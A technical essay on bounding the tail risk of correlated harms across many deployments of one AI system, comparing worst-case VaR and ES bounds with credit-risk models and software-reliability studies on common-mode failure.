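The matrix is most useful for totals in the middle of the range. It lowers the worst-case 99% VaR from 231 to 100, the true value. For the most extreme totals, it improves the limit by only a factor of five, because groups that are fully independent have the same matrix as groups that are independent only in pairs.

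When deployments differ in size, using the average correlation can produce a wrong limit. Suppose one of the 20 groups serves the largest customers and accounts for half of the 1,000 at stake, while the other groups share the rest equally. That group fails once in a hundred years, so the probability of a loss of at least 500 is about 1%. An assessor who knows every customer's size but uses 0.049 for every pair would calculate a variance of 535 and get a limit of 0.22% from Cantelli's inequality. The true variance is 2,605, which gives a valid limit of 1.07%. With unequal sizes, the average must weight each pair's correlation by the product of the pair's two losses.

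Differences in harm probability can also tighten a bound. If at least k of n deployments fail, removing any r deployments leaves at least k − r failures. Ramachandra and Natarajan remove the r riskiest deployments, bound the chance of at least k − r failures among the rest, and keep the lowest bound over all values of r. In their example of 12 uncorrelated events with probabilities from 6.5% to 97%, this lowers the bound on the chance that all of them occur from 3.8% to 0.64%. The lower bound is sharp and equals the chance that the two rarest events both occur.

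### Not every correlation is possible

Two yes-or-no events with different probabilities cannot have a correlation of 1. They cannot both occur more often than the rarer one does, so if q₁ is smaller than q₂, the highest possible correlation is

√[q₁(1 − q₂) / (q₂(1 − q₁))].

If two deployments have harm probabilities of 1% and 4%, their correlation can be at most 0.49. It reaches this maximum when the riskier deployment fails every time the safer one does, so a correlation that looks moderate can be the strongest dependence possible. For 1% and 10%, the maximum is 0.30. Strong negative correlations are impossible for rare events. For example, two deployments that each have a 1% harm probability and never fail in the same year have a correlation of only −0.0101.

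With three or more deployments, the pairwise correlations also constrain each other. Dhara, Das and Natarajan (2017), in *Worst-Case Expected Shortfall with Univariate and Bivariate Marginals*, give the example of requiring every pair among three fair coins to land on opposite sides. Any one pair can do this, but all three pairs cannot, because at least two of the coins must match. They point out that such contradictions can arise when analysts measure correlations over different periods or combine several experts' views.

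A correlation matrix can pass the usual check, that no weighted total has a negative variance, and still be impossible for yes-or-no variables. *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (2017) describes such a matrix for three fair coins. Another is the matrix in which each pair of coins has a correlation of −0.5. It passes the check, but each pair would match a quarter of the time, so the three matching probabilities would add up to 0.75. They must add up to at least 1, because at least one of the three pairs matches on every toss.

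No efficient general method is known for finding such contradictions. Deciding whether any joint distribution has a given set of pair probabilities is NP-complete, a result that Ramachandra and Natarajan credit to Pitowsky. A proposed distribution is quick to check, but every known method of finding one can take time that grows extremely fast with the number of events. For 1,000 deployments, the distribution needs at most 500,501 failure patterns, one more than the number of single and pair probabilities it has to match. The difficulty is choosing them from the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns.

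Pair probabilities computed from one complete dataset are always possible, because the data themselves are a joint distribution with those probabilities. But the sharp bound is still hard to compute. In *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026) proved that finding the exact largest or smallest chance that at least one event occurs is NP-hard, meaning at least as difficult as any NP-complete problem, even when the pair probabilities are known to be possible. Symmetry reduced the exact linear program from 2ⁿ unknowns to n + 1 for equal deployments, and it reduces the program for the 20 groups to 21 unknowns. Without such symmetry, the only practical bounds are usually valid but not sharp.

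### When the variance is infinite

A count of harm events cannot exceed n, so its variance is always finite. Losses in money may have no such ceiling. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is 1/(1 + x)². The mean loss is 1, but very large losses are common enough to make the variance infinite. The covariance limit is then also infinite, so it rules nothing out, and the correlation is undefined. A spreadsheet will still calculate a correlation from any finite set of records, but a single new extreme loss can change it greatly, however long the records are.

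The limit B still holds, because it requires only a finite mean. Each loss from this distribution has a 99% VaR of 9 and a 99% ES of 19. For 648 such losses, B is 12,312, and Rüschendorf reports a worst 99% VaR of 12,302. If the losses always rose and fell together, the VaR would be 5,832, less than half as much. He also reports that the worst VaR generally approaches B as the number of losses grows, so having many losses does not lower the worst case relative to B.

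Franke and Stolz's main theorem covers two losses with known distributions, known covariance and finite variances. To keep some information about dependence when losses are heavy-tailed, they take the product of the two losses, from which the covariance is calculated, and cap it at a chosen maximum. The average of the capped product is always finite and can replace the covariance in the worst-case calculation, but it contains little information about how the losses behave together beyond the cap.

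Bernard, Denuit and Vanduffel note that policy limits, reinsurance and the insurer's capital generally cap what an insurer can lose. This cap makes the variance of the insurer's losses finite, but others still bear any losses above it.

### Knowing the full distribution of pairs

When each deployment either causes harm or doesn't, the two harm probabilities and the correlation fully determine a pair's joint distribution. *How robust is the value-at-risk of credit risk portfolios?* (2015) makes this point about loan defaults. When losses vary in size, the joint distribution contains information that the correlation doesn't, such as how often both losses are very large. The joint distribution also exists when the variance is infinite and the correlation is undefined.

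In the simplest case, the losses are divided into separate pairs. We know the joint distribution of each pair but not how different pairs are related, so each pair acts as a single larger loss. Rüschendorf considers 600 losses with the same infinite-variance distribution. With no knowledge of dependence, the limit on the 99% VaR is about 11,390. If the two losses within each pair are known to be independent, it falls to 8,496. If they always move together, the ES of each pair is the sum of the two individual ES values, so B does not fall. Rüschendorf concludes that knowing the pair distributions can lower the limit considerably unless the paired losses have strong positive dependence.

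Pair distributions that share a loss can be inconsistent, as they were for the three coins. They are always consistent if the links between losses form a tree, meaning they never close into a loop, and if all pairs that include a given loss give it the same distribution. Dhara and colleagues show that the worst-case ES can then be computed efficiently. Their method also lets the assessor treat the pair distributions as approximate and choose how far the true ones may differ from them. If the assessor allows no difference, the result is the worst-case ES for exactly those pair distributions. As the allowed difference grows, the result rises to the ES of losses that all move together. A tree on 1,000 deployments has 999 links, so the method uses at most 999 of the 499,500 pairs.

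## How much do models with the same correlation differ?

Banks usually choose a model that gives a complete distribution of the total, rather than working from worst-case bounds, and set its parameters to match their estimates of default probability and correlation. Babbs and Johnson compared the models that banks commonly used from the mid-1990s. All of them are hidden-rate models, in which each year has its own unobserved failure rate and failures are independent once that rate is fixed. For example, a recession raises every borrower's default rate, so defaults cluster in bad years even if no borrower's default causes another's.

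The models differ in how they generate the rate. KMV and CreditMetrics give each borrower a hidden score, which represents the value of its assets, and the borrower defaults if the score falls below a threshold. The scores are correlated normal variables linked by a Gaussian copula. CreditRisk+ draws the rate from a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail. CreditPortfolioView calculates it from a normally distributed index of the economy. If all borrowers are alike, each model has only two free parameters, which are determined by the default probability and the correlation.

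### Three models and the bound

Babbs and Johnson's example is a pool of 1,000 loans with a default probability of 5% and a correlation of 7.66%. The average number of defaults is 50, with a standard deviation of 60.7.

| Defaults | Gaussian copula | CreditRisk+ | CreditPortfolioView | Highest possible with a hidden rate | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 14.4% | 15.2% | 13.0% | 40.3% | 48.8% |
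| At least 200 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| At least 500 | 0.05% | 0.04% | 0.11% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| At least 750 | 0.0004% | 0.0012% | 0.0029% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All 1,000 | 0.00000% | 0.00000% | 0.00000% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

At 200 defaults, the three models give almost identical estimates, but the true chance could be four times as high. At 500 defaults, the highest estimate is nearly three times the lowest, and the sharp maximum is 16 times the highest estimate. Babbs and Johnson conclude that estimates of severe losses depend far less on the default probability and the correlation than one might expect, and a great deal on the assumed shape of the distribution.

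The agreement at 200 is therefore weak evidence that the models are right. They all assume that the hidden rate varies smoothly, so once the two numbers are fixed, their results for moderately bad years can differ only a little. Rüschendorf reports a similar comparison for 10,000 loans with a default probability of 4.9% and a correlation of 0.0157. Three standard models give a 95% VaR between 10.0% and 10.1% of the loans, but other dependence structures with the same default probability and variance give values as low as 4.3% and as high as 16%.

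The range widens at higher confidence levels. Using the Gaussian copula, Bernard and colleagues calculate a 99.5% VaR of 15.15% of the portfolio for a very large portfolio of similar loans. If we know only the mean and variance of the loss, the VaR can be from 4.7% to 43.2%. They note that the Solvency II rules for European insurers and the Basel III rules for banks rely on this Gaussian model to set capital. *How robust is the value-at-risk of credit risk portfolios?* concludes that VaR estimates for credit portfolios at the high confidence levels in those rules are "not robust".

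*VaR and Expected Shortfall in Portfolios of Dependent Credit Risks* (Frey and McNeil, 2002) compares three standard models for 1,000 loans with a default probability of 5% and a correlation of 0.0578. The 99% VaR ranges from 237 to 268 across the models, while the 99.9% VaR ranges from 340 to 445. The formulas for equal deployments give worst cases of about 575 and 1,000 at these levels. Frey and McNeil also prove that the share of loans that default follows the hidden rate more closely as a portfolio grows. In a large portfolio, the tail of the total is therefore the tail of the hidden rate, the part of the model with the least data behind it.

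They also warn about which correlation to match. The correlation in the Gaussian copula is between the hidden scores, and it is usually much larger than the correlation between defaults. In one of their examples, a score correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a default correlation of 0.0255. Keeping the score correlation at 0.10 but replacing the normal distribution with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, raises the 99% VaR from 170 to 320. It also raises the default correlation, so part of the increase in VaR comes from an input that an assessor could in principle have measured.

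Fontana and colleagues calculated both ends of the possible range for 100 loans and compared them with a beta model. In this hidden-rate model, the rate follows a beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1.

| Default probability | Correlation | Possible 99% VaR | 99% VaR in the beta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1/6 | 1 to 22 | 9 |
| 0.3% | 1/2 | 0 to 21 | 4 |
| 0.3% | 5/6 | 0 to 7 | 0 |
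| 1.7% | 1/6 | 2 to 55 | 29 |
| 1.7% | 1/2 | 1 to 93 | 57 |
| 1.7% | 5/6 | 61 to 100 | 94 |

The beta model is at the bottom of the range in the third row and near the middle in the fourth. An assessor who uses it therefore cannot tell in advance whether the result will be optimistic or pessimistic, even with the correct correlation.

### A common shock

Babbs and Johnson have the reservation that the worst cases are pathological. We can test this by allowing only hidden-rate models, the kind that banks use. In their example, this restriction lowers the highest possible chance of at least 500 defaults only from 1.8% to 1.5%. In the running example, it lowers the highest possible chance of at least 500 failures from 0.21% to about 0.18%.

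The restriction has so little effect because a hidden-rate model can also produce a rare, very bad year. Babbs and Johnson prove that the worst hidden-rate model switches between only two rates. For 500 failures in the running example, the rate is about 53% in one year out of 550 and about 0.9% in the others.

The worst case for all 1,000 deployments failing is even simpler. Suppose a common shock makes every deployment fail with a yearly probability of 0.0505%, or about once in 1,981 years. In all other years, deployments fail independently with a probability of 0.95%. The harm probability and the chance that two given deployments both fail are then

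q = 0.000505 + 0.999495 × 0.0095 = 0.01

P(both fail) = 0.000505 + 0.999495 × 0.0095² = 0.000595.

These are the values in the running example, so the correlation is 0.05. The probability that all 1,000 deployments fail together is 0.0505%, which is the highest possible value for a very large number of deployments. For exactly 1,000, the maximum is 0.0514%. One event that disables every deployment is enough to produce this model.

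A beta model can match the same two inputs. Its parameters are

a = q(1 − ρ)/ρ = 0.19 and b = (1 − q)(1 − ρ)/ρ = 18.81.

In about half of all years, the hidden rate is below 0.1%, and in 1% of years it is above roughly 11%. The Gaussian copula also matches the inputs if the correlation between the hidden scores is about 0.31. The next table compares these models with the sharp upper bounds.

| Running example | Common shock | Beta model | Gaussian copula | Upper bound |
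|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 failures | 0.050% | 5.5% | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| At least 100 | 0.050% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| At least 200 | 0.050% | 0.10% | 0.19% | 1.4% |
| At least 500 | 0.050% | 0.0000085% | 0.0017% | 0.21% |
| All 1,000 | 0.050% | About 10⁻⁴¹ | Below 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.051% |
| 99% VaR | 17 | 111 | About 110 | 233 |
| 99% ES | 68 | 149 | About 164 | 233 |
| 99.9% VaR | 21 | 199 | About 240 | 719 |
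| 99.9% ES | 516 | 235 | About 300 | 720 |

The probability of at least 50 failures is about 110 times as high in the beta model as in the common-shock model, but the probability of at least 500 is nearly 6,000 times as high in the common-shock model. Neither model is therefore the conservative choice for every number of failures. The two models give the same failure probabilities for any pair of deployments and differ only for groups of three or more.

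The beta model and the Gaussian copula have almost the same 99% VaR, but their chances of at least 500 failures differ by a factor of about 200. An assessor who tried both therefore couldn't infer from the matching 99% VaR that the models also agree on the chance of at least half the deployments failing in a year.

### What Value at Risk hides

The common-shock model has a 99% VaR of 17, lower than the 18 for fully independent deployments. The shock is too rare to affect the worst 1% cut-off, but it accounts for a small part of the fixed 1% harm probability, so years without a shock have slightly less harm than they would under independence. Adding a rare catastrophe can therefore lower VaR. The model's VaR is 21 at the 99.9% level and jumps to 1,000 at the 99.95% level, which banks also use.

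The same jump explains much of the width of Fontana and colleagues' ranges. With 100 loans, a default probability of 1.7% and a correlation of 1/6, the 99% VaR can be as low as 2 or as high as 55. They give a distribution that attains the low value:

- no defaults in 41.1% of periods
- 2 defaults in 57.9%
- 55 defaults in 0.986%.

A distribution that attains the high value has 55 defaults in 1.014% of periods and 1 or 2 in the others. The two portfolios are almost equally dangerous, but their VaRs differ by a factor of more than 27 because 0.986% is just below the cut-off and 1.014% is just above it.

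ES avoids this problem. At the 99% level it is about 54.2 in the first distribution and 55 in the second.

ES also helps to explain why the worst VaR for loans with a default probability of 0.3% falls as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 5/6, if one loan defaults, any other given loan has about an 83% chance of defaulting too, so most defaults must happen in large clusters. But each loan defaults in only 0.3% of periods, so large clusters are too rare to fill the worst 1% of periods, and few defaults are left for the rest of that 1%. The worst 99% ES instead rises, from about 23 to 30.

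| Correlation | Worst 99% VaR | Worst 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 22 | About 23 |
| 1/2 | 21 | 30 |
| 5/6 | 7 | 30 |

A limit on VaR can even encourage concentration. Frey and McNeil consider 50 independent bonds that each cost 95 and repay 100, but have a 2% probability of defaulting and repaying nothing. An investor with 9,500 can buy 100 units of one bond or two units of each. The first portfolio loses everything in 2% of periods and makes a profit of 500 in the other 98%, so its 95% VaR is −500. The second has a 95% VaR of 100, because three or more bonds default in more than 5% of periods. The single bond therefore looks safer by VaR. The 95% ES reverses the order, with about 3,500 for the single bond and 186 for the spread portfolio. Frey and McNeil prove that, for any given amount invested, no portfolio of these bonds has a lower ES than the evenly spread one.

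ES still depends on the chosen level. In the running example, the 99% ES is lower with the common shock (68) than in the beta model (149), because the average includes many ordinary years along with the rare disaster. At the 99.9% level, ES is higher with the common shock (516) than in the beta model (235). The accuracy of ES also depends on the estimate of the rarest events. About 50 of the 68 comes from a shock that happens once in 1,981 years, so an assessor who leaves the shock out of the model will get a low ES as well as a low VaR.

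### Should a standard model fill the gap?

An assessor who knows only q and ρ can report the worst case or choose one of the many distributions that fit. One reason to choose is practical. In the running example, reserving for 233 failures ties up more than twice as much money as reserving for 111, to cover a dependence structure that the assessor has no positive reason to expect.

Standard models also rest on a real mechanism, which is that borrowers share an economy. A worst-case bound ignores this knowledge. *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* (Ansari and Lütkebohmert, 2024) argues for factor models on the grounds that they have an economic interpretation, are easier to estimate and behave in well-understood ways.

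The main technical objection to the Gaussian copula is that it lacks tail dependence, the tendency of extreme events to occur together however extreme they are. Suppose we keep the score correlation at 0.31 in the running example but lower the threshold until each deployment fails only once in 10,000 years. When one deployment fails, the probability that a particular other one also fails drops from nearly 6% to roughly 0.5%, and it approaches zero for still rarer failures. With a t copula, it would stay above a fixed positive value. Ansari and Lütkebohmert point out that the values of firms' assets often show tail dependence, so Gaussian models tend to understate the risk of extreme losses.

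The pricing of mortgage-backed debt before 2008 relied on this assumption. Banks pooled mortgage bonds and other loans into collateralised debt obligations, and sold the pool in slices. The lowest slice absorbed the first losses, and the senior slices lost money only if a large share of the pool defaulted. David Li proposed the Gaussian copula for valuing such products in 2000, and it became the standard tool. But the value of a senior slice depends on the probability that many loans default together, which q and ρ do not determine. In Babbs and Johnson's pool, a slice that is safe until 500 loans default would have a 0.05% probability of loss under the Gaussian copula, and up to 1.8% under other models with the same inputs.

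Traders had evidence against the model before the crisis. When they fitted it to the market prices of different slices of the same pool, each slice required a different correlation, although a pool has only one dependence structure. Then house prices fell across the US, mortgages defaulted together, and many top-rated senior slices lost much of their value. Ansari and Lütkebohmert cite a 2010 analysis by Donnelly and Embrechts that criticised the Gaussian copula in particular for failing to reproduce such clusters of defaults.

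This record does not settle the dispute in favour of worst-case bounds, because the inputs were wrong too. Analysts had estimated default probabilities and correlations largely from years of rising house prices, and both estimates proved too low. A worst-case bound calculated from them would have carried no guarantee, but it would have shown how much of a senior slice's apparent safety came from the copula.

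Some evidence also favours the Gaussian copula. Ansari and Lütkebohmert describe a 2015 study by Koziol and colleagues of stress tests for 17 German banks. It found the Gaussian copula suitable for scenarios that already assume extreme losses and high correlations, while copulas with heavier tails suited milder scenarios. This is reassuring for stress tests, where the analyst specifies the disaster in advance, but it does not help an assessor who needs to know how likely the disaster is.

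Maximum entropy is another way to choose a distribution. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible patterns of failure. Its supporters argue that the distribution with the highest entropy, among all those that match the known facts, adds the least unsupported information. For equal deployments with known q and ρ, it makes the probability of exactly j failures proportional to the number of ways to choose j deployments, multiplied by

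e^(αj + βj²),

where α and β are set to match the mean and variance.

In the running example, this model behaves much like the common-shock model. An ordinary year has about 9 or 10 failures on average, but in roughly one year out of 1,950, about 990 deployments fail. Producing the correlation requires a positive β, and the squared term then gives very large totals so much weight that a second peak appears near 1,000. The 99% VaR is only 18, while the chance of at least 500 failures is about 0.051%, which is 30 times the value for the Gaussian copula. Both models are standard choices when only pairwise correlations are known, but this one, though designed to be neutral, comes close to the worst case for total failure.

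Ansari and Lütkebohmert keep the assumption of a hidden rate but let the parameters or the copula vary within stated limits, then calculate the highest and lowest ES that result. Since the hidden-rate assumption alone barely lowers the sharp bound, most of the reduction has to come from those limits. An assessor who rules out a copula with a common shock needs a reason beyond the values of q and ρ.

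Calculating the worst case is most useful for checking a model that another party chose. Bernard and colleagues propose that supervisors compare a firm's capital figure with the highest and lowest values consistent with the same moments, and treat the figure with care if those two values are far apart. In the running example, a firm could report a 99% VaR of 17 or 111 without misstating the harm probability or the correlation. A supervisor who also calculated the worst case of 233 would know that the difference came from the firm's choice of model.

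## Why do deployments of one AI system fail together?

Deployments of one AI system share the same defects, but that alone doesn't make them fail together. Suppose a model mishandles one request in a million, and each deployment receives 10,000 requests a year from its own customers. About 1% of the deployments then cause harm in a year. If the requests to different deployments are independent, so are the failures, and the 99% VaR for 1,000 deployments is only 18 harmful deployments.

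Failures among copies of a fixed model may be positively correlated because the copies receive the same inputs, because the assessor doesn't know the model's failure rate, or because a single event activates a hidden defect in all of them. Sharing a model is not enough to create this correlation. Copies that receive unrelated inputs generally fail independently given the model's failure rate, a property called conditional independence. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* warns that an upstream fault can reach every customer, but it can do so without harming many of them in the same year.

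### Copies that receive the same inputs

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each deployment's year turns on one decisive input, which causes harm with probability q. Two copies meet the same decisive input with probability c, and otherwise meet unrelated ones. If they respond identically to identical inputs, then whenever they share the input, both fail with probability q instead of q². So

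P(both fail) = cq + (1 − c)q².

Subtracting q² and dividing by q − q² gives

ρ = c.

In the running example, a correlation of 0.05 would mean that two deployments share their decisive input in one year out of 20. Their customers might all ask about the same news story, for instance, or upload the same widely circulated document. The formula does not include the probability of harm, so halving the model's failure rate leaves this correlation unchanged.

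The assumption that copies respond identically is often too strong. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on redundant software, reports that identical copies all fail together when exposed to the same demands. But it also cites records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, which ran two copies of the same software without keeping them exactly in step. These computers survived 82% of software failures, because many of those failures required an internal state that did not arise in both copies. The review also describes an experiment in which researchers retried a failed program with slightly different input. Depending on the fault, the program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time.

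Copies of an AI model can also differ in their instructions, their documents and the random choices they make when generating text. Let κ be the correlation between two deployments' failures when they do share an input. The formula then becomes

ρ = cκ,

which is at its highest when κ = 1, as for copies that respond identically.

### Copies compared with separately written programs

Software engineers were studying κ by the 1980s. They hoped to make critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program independently and letting the versions vote on each answer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why programs written independently don't fail independently.

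Imagine all the programs that different programmers might write to one specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is the failure probability q of a randomly chosen program. Two independently written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². For a random input that both receive, this gives

P(both fail) = q² + σ², and therefore κ = σ²/[q(1 − q)],

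where σ² is the variance of θ across inputs. The failures are independent only if σ² is zero, which requires every input to be equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is equally likely to be either, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

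Copies of a single program are the extreme case. The program either fails on an input or doesn't, so θ is always 0 or 1, σ² reaches its maximum of q(1 − q), and κ is 1.

For illustration, Eckhardt and Lee chose a population of programs in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures and the hardest inputs cause 10% of the programs to fail. A single program fails on about one input in 5,000. Their figures imply a κ of about 0.03. Even at this low value, two versions fail together about 145 times as often as they would if they were independent, and identical copies would fail together about 34 times as often as the two versions do. A designer would need 17 versions to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if the versions failed independently.

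Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could adequately describe joint failures, since the chance of a joint failure varies with the input. In their model, each version fails on a given input with probability θ, and three versions all fail with a probability equal to the average of θ³ over inputs. The mean q and variance σ² of θ do not determine that average.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases. The researchers checked the outputs against another program that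 had already passed several million tests.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed, when about 126 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. Programmers at both universities made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which was unsafe given the limited precision of the arithmetic, and more than one overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

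The counts also give an estimate of about 0.018 for κ. On average, a pair of programs failed together on 13 of the million cases, while 0.36 would be expected if failures were independent. If two deployments share their decisive input in 5% of years, their correlation would be 0.05 for identical copies and about 0.0009 for separately written programs like these.

The figure of 0.018 is not a reliable estimate for AI models. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications. Different language models can learn from much of the same data, and researchers have begun to measure how many errors they share. Still, the comparison shows that using the same program everywhere gives up whatever protection different programs would provide.

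Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, found that two software versions deliberately built with different methods can fail together less often than independent versions would, if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. They stress that this is a theoretical possibility. It does not extend to identical copies of one system, because an input that is hard for one copy is hard for all of them.

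### A shared failure rate that nobody knows

Littlewood and Miller also found that the choice of program and the choice of input play symmetric roles in the model. Eckhardt and Lee considered two randomly chosen programs running on one input. If we instead consider one randomly chosen program running on two unrelated inputs, the result depends on how much failure rates vary from program to program.

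An assessor who insures a new AI model is in much the same position, because the model's failure rate is unknown. Call it R. Once R is fixed, two deployments with unrelated inputs both fail with probability R². If the assessor's belief about R has mean q and variance τ², averaging gives

P(both fail) = q² + τ², and therefore ρ = τ²/[q(1 − q)].

Suppose the assessor gives a 90% chance to a rate of 0.1% and a 10% chance to a rate of 9.1%. The mean is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%, as in the running example. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.09² = 0.000729, and dividing by 0.0099 gives a correlation of about 0.074.

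The deployments here are correlated because each failure is evidence about their shared failure rate, not because anything physical connects them. If one deployment fails, the assessor's confidence in the higher rate rises from 10% to 91%, and the probability that another given deployment fails rises from 1% to 8.3%. If 100 deployments instead complete a year without harm, confidence in the higher rate falls to about one in 110,000, and the correlation for the remaining deployments falls below 0.0001. An assessor who knew the true rate from the start would put the correlation at zero.

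Knight and Leveson's 27 programs are a real example of such variation. Suppose someone picks one at random and installs it everywhere. Its expected failure probability on a test is 0.07%. If it fails one test, the probability that it fails another, unrelated test rises to 0.55%, mainly because the first failure suggests that it is the worst of the 27.

In the credit models that banks use, the hidden rate can change from year to year, so profits from good years can cover losses in bad ones. An AI model's hidden rate stays the same as long as the model and its use do. If the true rate is 9.1%, about 91 of the 1,000 deployments cause harm every year, and an insurer who reads the 10% as one bad year in ten will wrongly expect nine good years.

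### A latent defect that one event activates

Some defects do nothing until a particular event occurs. A scheduling system that mishandles leap days, for example, could run without trouble for years and then fail for every customer on the same date. Let π be the probability that such an event happens in a given year and makes every deployment fail. In other years, deployments fail independently with probability r. Then q = π + (1 − π)r, and working out the probability that two deployments both fail gives

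ρ = π(1 − r)/q.

When r is small, this is close to π/q, the share of a deployment's failures that the event causes. A correlation of 0.05 means the event causes about one failure in 20. Since the harm probability is 1%, the event can happen only about once in 2,000 years, as in the common-shock model that matched the running example.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other systems are built on. An event that triggers a defect in one of those models could therefore affect much of the market. An update, an attacker or a failure that spreads between agents could have the same effect as the leap day.

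Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that adding more agents cannot diversify such a shock away. Both work at the US Federal Reserve, though they write in their own names. In their theorem, each agent's loss has two parts. One is a shared loss of size M, which strikes all the agents together with probability p. The other is the agent's own loss, which is independent of the rest and has mean μ. The agents' own losses average out as the fleet grows, but the shared loss does not. If p is at most 1 − α, the expected shortfall (ES) of the average loss at level α approaches

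Mp/(1 − α) + μ,

while the mean loss is only Mp + μ. With M = 1, p = 3% and μ = 0.15, the 95% ES approaches 0.75, compared with a mean of 0.18. Their simulation of 2,048 agents gave 0.752. For the common shock in the running example, the same formula shows that the 99% ES approaches 5.95% of all deployments, nearly six times the mean, however many deployments there are.

However, the theorem assumes a common shock. Copies of a model with unrelated inputs and no triggering event do not share one, although Nagaraj and Lee write that sharing a foundation model "means sharing a common shock". An assessor needs separate evidence about the event to estimate p.

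Nagaraj and Lee also simulate a fleet of customer-service agents, using parameters they call illustrative. In 3% of episodes, an agent enters an adversarial state in which harmful actions become much more likely and cause larger losses that are harder to reverse. Agents that share a model tend to enter this state together because of a hidden common factor. They use the simulation to estimate the capital each agent needs at the 99% level.

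| Fleet | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents sharing a model | $782 |

By their own figures, the shared fleet gets two-thirds of the possible reduction in capital from diversification. The capital falls from $2,245 for one agent to $782, or 35% of that amount, for the average loss of 256 agents. Complete diversification would lower it to the expected loss of $59. They nevertheless call the fleet's losses "near-comonotone", which means that the losses almost always rise and fall together, and conclude that such a fleet earns "zero diversification credit". If the losses were fully comonotone, the average loss would behave exactly like the loss of one agent, and the capital would stay at $2,245.

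Nagaraj and Lee set the correlation in the simulation at 0.55, which is also not close to one. This is the correlation between hidden scores, like the one in the Gaussian copula, and it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21 between the yes-or-no events of entering the adversarial state. Under these assumptions, sharing a model multiplies the necessary capital in the simulation by about five. That is a serious increase, but an insurer who took "near-comonotone" literally would hold almost three times as much capital as needed in the simulation.

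### One correlation, very different totals

We can now give each cause a correlation of 0.05 in the running example and compare the totals.

As an example of shared inputs, suppose one widely circulated input appears each year. It reaches each deployment with probability 22.4%, independently of the others, and determines whether that deployment fails. Two given deployments both receive it with probability 0.224², or about 0.05. In one year out of a hundred, the input is harmful, and the roughly 224 deployments that receive it all fail, along with about 8 others.

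For the unknown rate, the assessor gives a 90% chance to a rate of 0.26% and a 10% chance to 7.7%. For the latent defect, we use the common shock that occurs about once in 1,981 years and makes every deployment fail.

| Harm events in a year | Shared input | Unknown rate | Latent defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 1.0% | 10% | 0.05% |
| At least 100 | 1.0% | 0.045% | 0.05% |
| At least 200 | 0.99% | Below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.05% |
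| At least 500 | Below 10⁻⁷⁰ | Below 10⁻³⁰ | 0.05% |
| 99% ES | 231 | About 92 | 68 |

Of the three causes, the unknown rate is the worst for 50 failures, the shared input for 100 or 200, and the latent defect for 500. An assessor who has measured only q and ρ cannot tell which column applies, and a real system may combine all three.

The shared input is the most surprising case, because its 99% ES of 231 is close to the worst possible value of about 233.5, even though it arises under ordinary conditions. About a fifth of the customers receive the same document, and once in a hundred years the model mishandles it.

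An assessor who knows that shared inputs cause the correlation still does not know the tail. Suppose that in 5% of years all 1,000 deployments receive the same decisive input, and in other years they share nothing. The correlation is again 0.05, but now all 1,000 fail together in 0.05% of years. Suppose instead that customers are split into 20 equal industries and always share their decisive input within an industry but never across industries. This is the earlier example of 20 independent groups, where the average correlation is almost the same but all 1,000 practically never fail together. The two cases differ because the size of a bad year depends on how many deployments share the same input, while c measures only how often two of them do.

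## Can the harm probability and the correlation be measured?

The bounds so far assume a harm probability of 1% and a correlation of 0.05, but an assessor has to estimate both from records of past harm. For rare harms, the records of 1,000 deployments contain much less information than their size suggests.

### What one year of records contains

Suppose 12 of the 1,000 deployments cause harm in a year. The natural estimate of q is 1.2%. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, depends on the correlation. After T years, the variance of the estimate is

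V/(n²T) = q(1 − q)[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / (nT).

If failures were independent, the standard error after one year would be about 0.3 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.05 it is 2.2 points, more than twice the 1% that the assessor wants to measure. The 1,000 deployments then provide as much information about q as 20 independent ones. Adding more deployments barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent deployments cannot exceed 1/ρ. Lowering the standard error to a tenth of q would take about 10 years with independent failures and about 500 years with a correlation of 0.05.

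A single year provides no information at all about a correlation common to all pairs. It might seem that we could count how many of the 499,500 pairs failed together and compare that share with q². If j deployments fail, the share of failing pairs is j(j − 1)/(n(n − 1)), and the estimate of q is j/n. Putting both into the formula for the correlation always gives

−1/(n − 1),

or about −0.001, whether 10 deployments failed or 900. One year can reveal that failures cluster within certain industries, but a cause that reaches every deployment leaves no such pattern. It shows up only in how much the total varies from year to year. If s² is the variance of the yearly totals, the estimate is

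ρ ≈ [s²/(nq(1 − q)) − 1] / (n − 1).

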